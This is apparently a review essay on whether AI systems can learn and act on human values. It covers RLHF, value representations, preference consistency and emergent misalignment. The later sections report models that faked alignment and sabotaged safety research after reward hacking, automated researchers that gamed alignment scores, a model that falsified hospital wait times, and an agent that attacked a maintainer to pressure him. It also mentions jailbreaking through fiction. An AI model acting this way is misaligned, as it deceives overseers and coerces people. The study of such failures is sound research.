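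Their case study compared two methods of choosing each next word in GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. The first produced text that was statistically closer to human writing, scoring 87 against 83. The second scored higher on a stated standard that combines coherence and variety, by 90 to 82. Human judges preferred the second method's text even though it was less like human writing, with 66% choosing it for coherence and about 60% for fluency. But the researchers relied on people's preferences to decide which standard was better, and this is a form of the evidence they distrust.

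They also mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human play and surpassed a version that had studied it. But Go has rules that define winning, and nobody has agreed on similar rules for human values.

The weakest part of Rodemann and colleagues' proposal is the claim that it is easy to find axioms of rational preference that "meet broad social consensus". That may be true of the rule about tea and water, but an AI could obey that rule perfectly and still have no basis for deciding whether to buy the cigarettes. Even some formal axioms are disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, deny that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. Principles with more content, such as "be helpful", win wide agreement partly because they are vague. Somebody has to make them precise, and that will usually be the developer unless a public body does it.

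### From fact to norm

Suppose a perfect survey found that 80% of people think an AI should tell a dying patient the truth. To conclude that the AI should tell the truth, researchers would also have to assume that an AI ought to do what most people think is right. They could survey people on whether AI should follow the majority, but they would need the same assumption to act on the result.

*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting how a population will judge a moral question from applying a moral norm correctly. A model can do either without being able to do the other. The paper criticises researchers who test moral reasoning with questionnaires from moral foundations theory, because a high score for care shows only that a model treats harm as important, not that it can work out what to do about it.

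Every proposal therefore has to add an assumption about what an AI ought to do, as Armstrong did when he chose to count people's mental comparisons as their real preferences.

| Proposal | Evidence about people | Added assumption | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for a role | What those affected accept, or would accept | Fair agreement gives a standard its authority | Negotiate, or use separate AIs |
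| Hadfield's institutions | What a society permits and punishes | An AI should follow the society it works in | Let courts, juries and debate decide |
| Moral graph | Which value participants call wiser | An AI should use the value they call wisest | Find a value that balances both, or make no recommendation |
| Thick models of value | What people care about, and why | Only values that meet certain conditions count | Compare reasons and look for a broader value |
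| Stated axioms | Which principles people endorse | Principles outrank the choices that break them | Choose a rule for combining views |

The proposals can conflict. If the girl considering an abortion lives in a town that condemns it, an AI following local norms might discourage her, while one following "Informed Autonomy" would help her make her own decision, and the axiom about tea and water would not help her.

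RLHF also settles disagreements between raters, though its users may not realise how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on many people's comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The developer's choice of which replies to show can therefore decide which group's favourite wins.

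Klingefjord and colleagues think most conflicts between values disappear once people consider the values behind their slogans or notice that their values suit different situations. They left only about 4% of conflicts unresolved. That figure is low partly because an arrow between two values on their graph needs only a majority, so a 55 to 45 split looks the same as near-unanimity.

Even careful interviews will leave some disagreements. The Christian participant, for example, had rejected the seemingly fair compromise of helping each person follow their own faith. She might accept an AI of her own that advised only Christians, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour separate AIs where these would do little harm to others. But people can't each have their own AI deciding who gets a hospital bed. Where agreement matters but people can't reach it, the researchers suggest working out what those people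 would agree to if they bargained fairly. This avoids a deadlock but gives much of the power to whoever defines fair bargaining.

### Can an AI follow a standard once people agree on one?

Researchers have begun to study normative competence in language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) discusses how to design models that have it, and *NormGym* (2026) evaluates it through social interaction.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports tests of nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas for AI agents. The researchers looked for signs of any coherent policy, rather than for the right values. For example, they checked whether a model's verdict stayed the same when only superficial details changed, and whether it avoided options plainly worse than another permitted one. They argue that current agents lack the consistency that alignment requires.

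Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, shifted the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. The test used only three dilemmas, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But a developer could negotiate a standard with everyone affected, train a model to follow it, and then change how often the model breaks it just by adjusting the temperature.

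## Do language models already contain a usable model of human values?

An AI may break a standard because it represents the standard badly, or it may represent the standard well and still act differently. Millidge expected the second problem to be harder. On this view, a language model would learn human concepts of value from human writing, and larger models would form clearer ones. Developers would still have to train the model to act on those concepts. The model would also have to keep acting on them under optimisation, whether from its own search for highly rated actions or from users' search for prompts that get round its training.

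In 2023 the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Millidge noticed that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, and doubted that OpenAI had trained it on examples of such songs. Millidge thought it more likely that ChatGPT had learned to link one party with "good" and applied the link to a new case. But users could sometimes get around its training by placing a request inside an elaborate fictional story. Researchers have since tested each part of the prediction more carefully.

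### Naming the values at stake

The simplest way to find out what a model knows about values is to ask it. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 about 31,000 everyday situations that people had typed into an online demo, and had it list the values, rights and duties relevant to each. GPT-4 produced 218,000 entries and marked whether each one supported the action, opposed it or could do either. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's wellbeing counts in favour. Three people checked each entry in a tenth of the collection. All three approved 91% of the entries, and all three accepted the marking for 87%. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the collection, and people preferred the lists from its three largest versions to GPT-4's.

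The checkers suggested a missing entry only 0.35% of the time, but approving a sensible list is easier than noticing what it leaves out. A list also has no weights, so it wouldn't settle whether a smoker's health or freedom of choice should come first.

A model that lacks the weights may be able to learn them from a particular person. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether this is easier for a model that groups actions as people do. They asked people to rate the morality of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to judge how similar the actions were. They also obtained similarity scores from 16 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models.

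A simple learning program then used one model's similarity scores to predict how people would rate actions it hadn't tried. In a simplified version, the prediction is an average of the ratings it has already received, weighted by similarity. Suppose stealing sweets was rated 20 and returning a lost wallet was rated 90, and the program has to predict the rating for stealing a wallet. If the weights are 90% for stealing sweets and 10% for returning the wallet, it predicts 27. If the weights are based on subject matter, with 80% for returning the wallet and 20% for stealing sweets, it predicts 76 and may well try the theft.

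The program spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions, with the human ratings as its reward, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The closer a model's similarity scores were to people's, the better the program's choices were and the fewer actions it took that people had rated below 50. The same was true for most of the ten values the researchers tested, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarity scores didn't help when the reward was the number of letters in the description, so they seem to help with human values in particular. But all the actions came from one category of an ethics dataset, and the ratings came from English-speaking Americans.

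### Schwartz's circle inside a model

Other researchers have looked for values in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, had small open models answer thousands of real user queries, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer expressed a given one of Schwartz's ten values. For each value they calculated

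value direction = average activations when the answer expresses the value − average activations when it doesn't

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations makes the model express the value more strongly. In one seven-billion-parameter model, this raised scores on Schwartz's six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Strengthening "power" led to more power-seeking and more ethical violations in a test based on text adventure games, while strengthening "benevolence" reduced both.

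The ten directions also formed a rough version of Schwartz's circle. A two-dimensional map captured 72.5% of the variation between them, and the four broad groups of values fell roughly where the theory puts them (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a score of 0.75 out of 1 for the order of values in a model trained to check whether actions fit them. Both results suggest that models represent how values relate to one another, but a model that had learned only which ideas people mention together could also have overlapping directions. For example, an answer that expresses benevolence will often express concern for everyone's welfare too. According to Millidge, people also learn values largely by picking up which ideas are mentioned together.

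Larger models are good at recognising which action expresses which value. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options expressing different Schwartz values. When told to pick the option that best expressed a particular value, four well-known models were right 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of 91.3% for two human experts on a small sample. The test may have been a little easy for two of the models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, because they had written the options.

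The researchers also let ten models choose freely and compared their choices with those of 47 Americans. The models' average priorities correlated at 0.99 with the people's. But correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The models matched the average person but showed almost none of the variety among people. Even the match with the average may partly reflect the options offered. In a family quarrel, for example, the option that expresses power may be bad advice, and a person and a model could both avoid it without sharing any values.

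### Do models have preferences of their own?

A model that can identify the honest option won't necessarily choose it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices are consistent enough to count as preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

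They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their formula resembles the one used in RLHF, but it gives each outcome a spread as well as an average:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much the outcome's utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a σ of 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

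Utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in about 25% of trios. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text. This would fit Millidge's view that values come largely from language, although the similarity could also arise because developers train their assistants in similar ways.

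Consistent preferences can still be bad ones. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such exchange rates, they fitted a curve to each country:

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(difference in b / a). When a is small, the model's preferences depend little on the number of lives, and the exchange rate is very sensitive to differences in b. With an a of 0.1, a difference in b of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. Yet if each outcome has a σ of 1, the model would pick the favoured country in only about 56% of choices between equal numbers of lives. A large exchange rate could therefore come from a slight bias combined with indifference to the number of lives, which would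 be a different but serious fault.

The researchers also found that training can change these preferences. After they trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even on questions outside the training data.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that results like the exchange rates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on both a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country and a five-point scale with a neutral option. It ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale.

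They found similar instability in other tests. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses of five leading models by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating also changed which applicants the models favoured.

The neutral answers don't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, and Mazeika and colleagues had already warned that GPT-4o might deny any preference if asked outright. A person might also sincerely call all lives equal and still show a bias when forced to choose. The stronger objection to *Utility Engineering* is that a forced choice can't show what a model would do when it is free to treat people equally. The neutral option also doesn't affect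 most of the consistency results, because Khan and colleagues tried it only on questions about lives in different countries. A more informative test would be to have a model divide an aid budget and check whether the bias affected where the money went.

### Stated values and conduct

Real conversations are less artificial than surveys. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, analysed the values that appear in people's interactions with language models and arranged them in a hierarchy. Such data show which values a model expresses in ordinary use. But the user chooses the subject, so a model helping with a household budget will talk about thrift regardless of what it would do elsewhere, and it can recommend honesty without giving anything up.

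Researchers can also compare a model's account of its values with its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire correlated only 0.32 with their choices in the Reddit dilemmas. The correlation for people was 0.41, so their answers and choices also agreed only weakly. Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference between the two figures is too small to mean much. People also gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma only 69.4% of the time, and this inconsistency lowers their correlation.

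A human baseline matters in such studies, and *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticises earlier work for lacking one. In its experiment, which was about beliefs rather than values, a model almost always attacked the target it had called the best defended. After training on a small sample of human decisions, it did so less than half as often.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what models judge to be right with what they do when they have a reason to do wrong. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, if the figure is below 30. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3 said to report 38 minutes. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes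 in 20 of 32 attempts.

OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. The format might explain part of this gap, because the model could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter. But the gap was smaller in matching scenarios that used the same format without the temptation, so the temptation also contributed.

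The result also depended on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the research institute Ai2's Tulu 3 start from identical weights, but only Meta's model showed a gap. This is good evidence for Millidge's distinction between learning about values and acting on them.

When the two models whose choices didn't match their judgments reasoned about the stakes before acting, the gap narrowed. However, reasoning seemed to move them towards whatever rule the scenario stated. It moved OLMo-3 towards following a written approval rule even when doing so would harm somebody outside the organisation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gives less reason to expect reasoning to help in general. Across 4,941 scenarios, models wrote dialogue that didn't match their stated values even after reasoning explicitly about those values,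 and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that behaves well may stop doing so after a little more training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models on code with security flaws and found that the models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports can have the same effect.

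*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broader misconduct largely disappeared. Since the code was identical, the model must have been responding to what the code implied about whoever supplied it.

This is roughly what one would expect if a model's concepts work as Millidge thinks people's do, so that approval of one idea spreads to nearby ideas. If a model represents sabotaging a user's code as close to deceit and cruelty, rewarding the sabotage may make the others more likely too. Flawed code written for a class is closer to teaching, so rewarding it does little harm. The resemblance to the brain is loose, though, because these experiments measure a model's behaviour and activations, whereas Millidge's account of valence involves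 a separate part of the brain that scores concepts.

A rival explanation is that the model adopts a character. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a model that sometimes wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona" before behaving badly. Millidge pointed out in 2023 that a model must understand virtue well to portray its opposite, so a better understanding of values might also make it better at playing a villain.

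*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides direct evidence for this explanation. It identifies a pattern of activations that was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and existed before the extra training began. Blocking the pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes similar patterns in separately trained models.

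Training might instead spread misconduct by accident, because the changes that help a model write flawed code also affect its other behaviour. The persona study tested this by removing the same pattern from the updates to the model's weights. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6%, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

Misconduct appears unevenly across subjects, whereas one might expect it to be even if a single character were responsible for all of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations from before the bad training to predict which questions it would later answer badly. The training also tended to shift the model's activations in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions. These results fit the linked-concepts explanation better than the single-character one. Both may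 be partly right, since a character is itself a cluster of linked traits, some closer to bad code than others.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the spread as contested and notes that measurements change substantially with a different judge or threshold. Some tests also don't distinguish malicious answers from incompetent ones.

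### Misalignment without bad intentions

Developers can cause the problem without choosing bad examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The models then pretended to be aligned in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another. This is close to what Millidge feared, because the pressure to score highly produced the cheating. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models cheated as much as before, but the other misconduct no longer followed. As with the security course, changing what the original act implied kept the model from misbehaving in other ways.

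Filtering the training data may not be enough to prevent this. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that training a model to contradict its own beliefs can misalign it even if the text is harmless. Two automated screens flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any set of false statements, compared with 75.8% to 99% of the examples of bad medical or risky financial advice. They also couldn't distinguish two versions of the false statements, only one of which misaligned the model. If the model learns to be dishonest because it is asserting things it represents as false, no screen that reads only the text could detect this reliably, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on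 what the model believes.

### The models of late 2026

Millidge's prediction about knowledge has held up well for values that most people share, but less well for the differences between people. Evidence is also growing that developers can get models to act on this knowledge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which one Claude model designed further training for an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on ten alignment failures. Published training pipelines use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples. So little data may have been enough because the model already had the relevant concepts and needed only a little training to use them, though the experiment didn't test this.

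The experiment covered only those ten failures. Anthropic says that such tests are only proxies for real misconduct, and that it didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some of the automated researchers also tried to game the scores instead of reducing misconduct as instructed, for example by writing training data that imitated the test.

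The prediction of difficulty looks most accurate for robustness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in the model's system card. By September, it had raised the rating to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. These ratings also depend on a model's capabilities, so a low rating doesn't show that the model has good values.

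The problem extends beyond one company. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to provoke serious misconduct in models from six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and published a description of the failures it found. It also cited a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.
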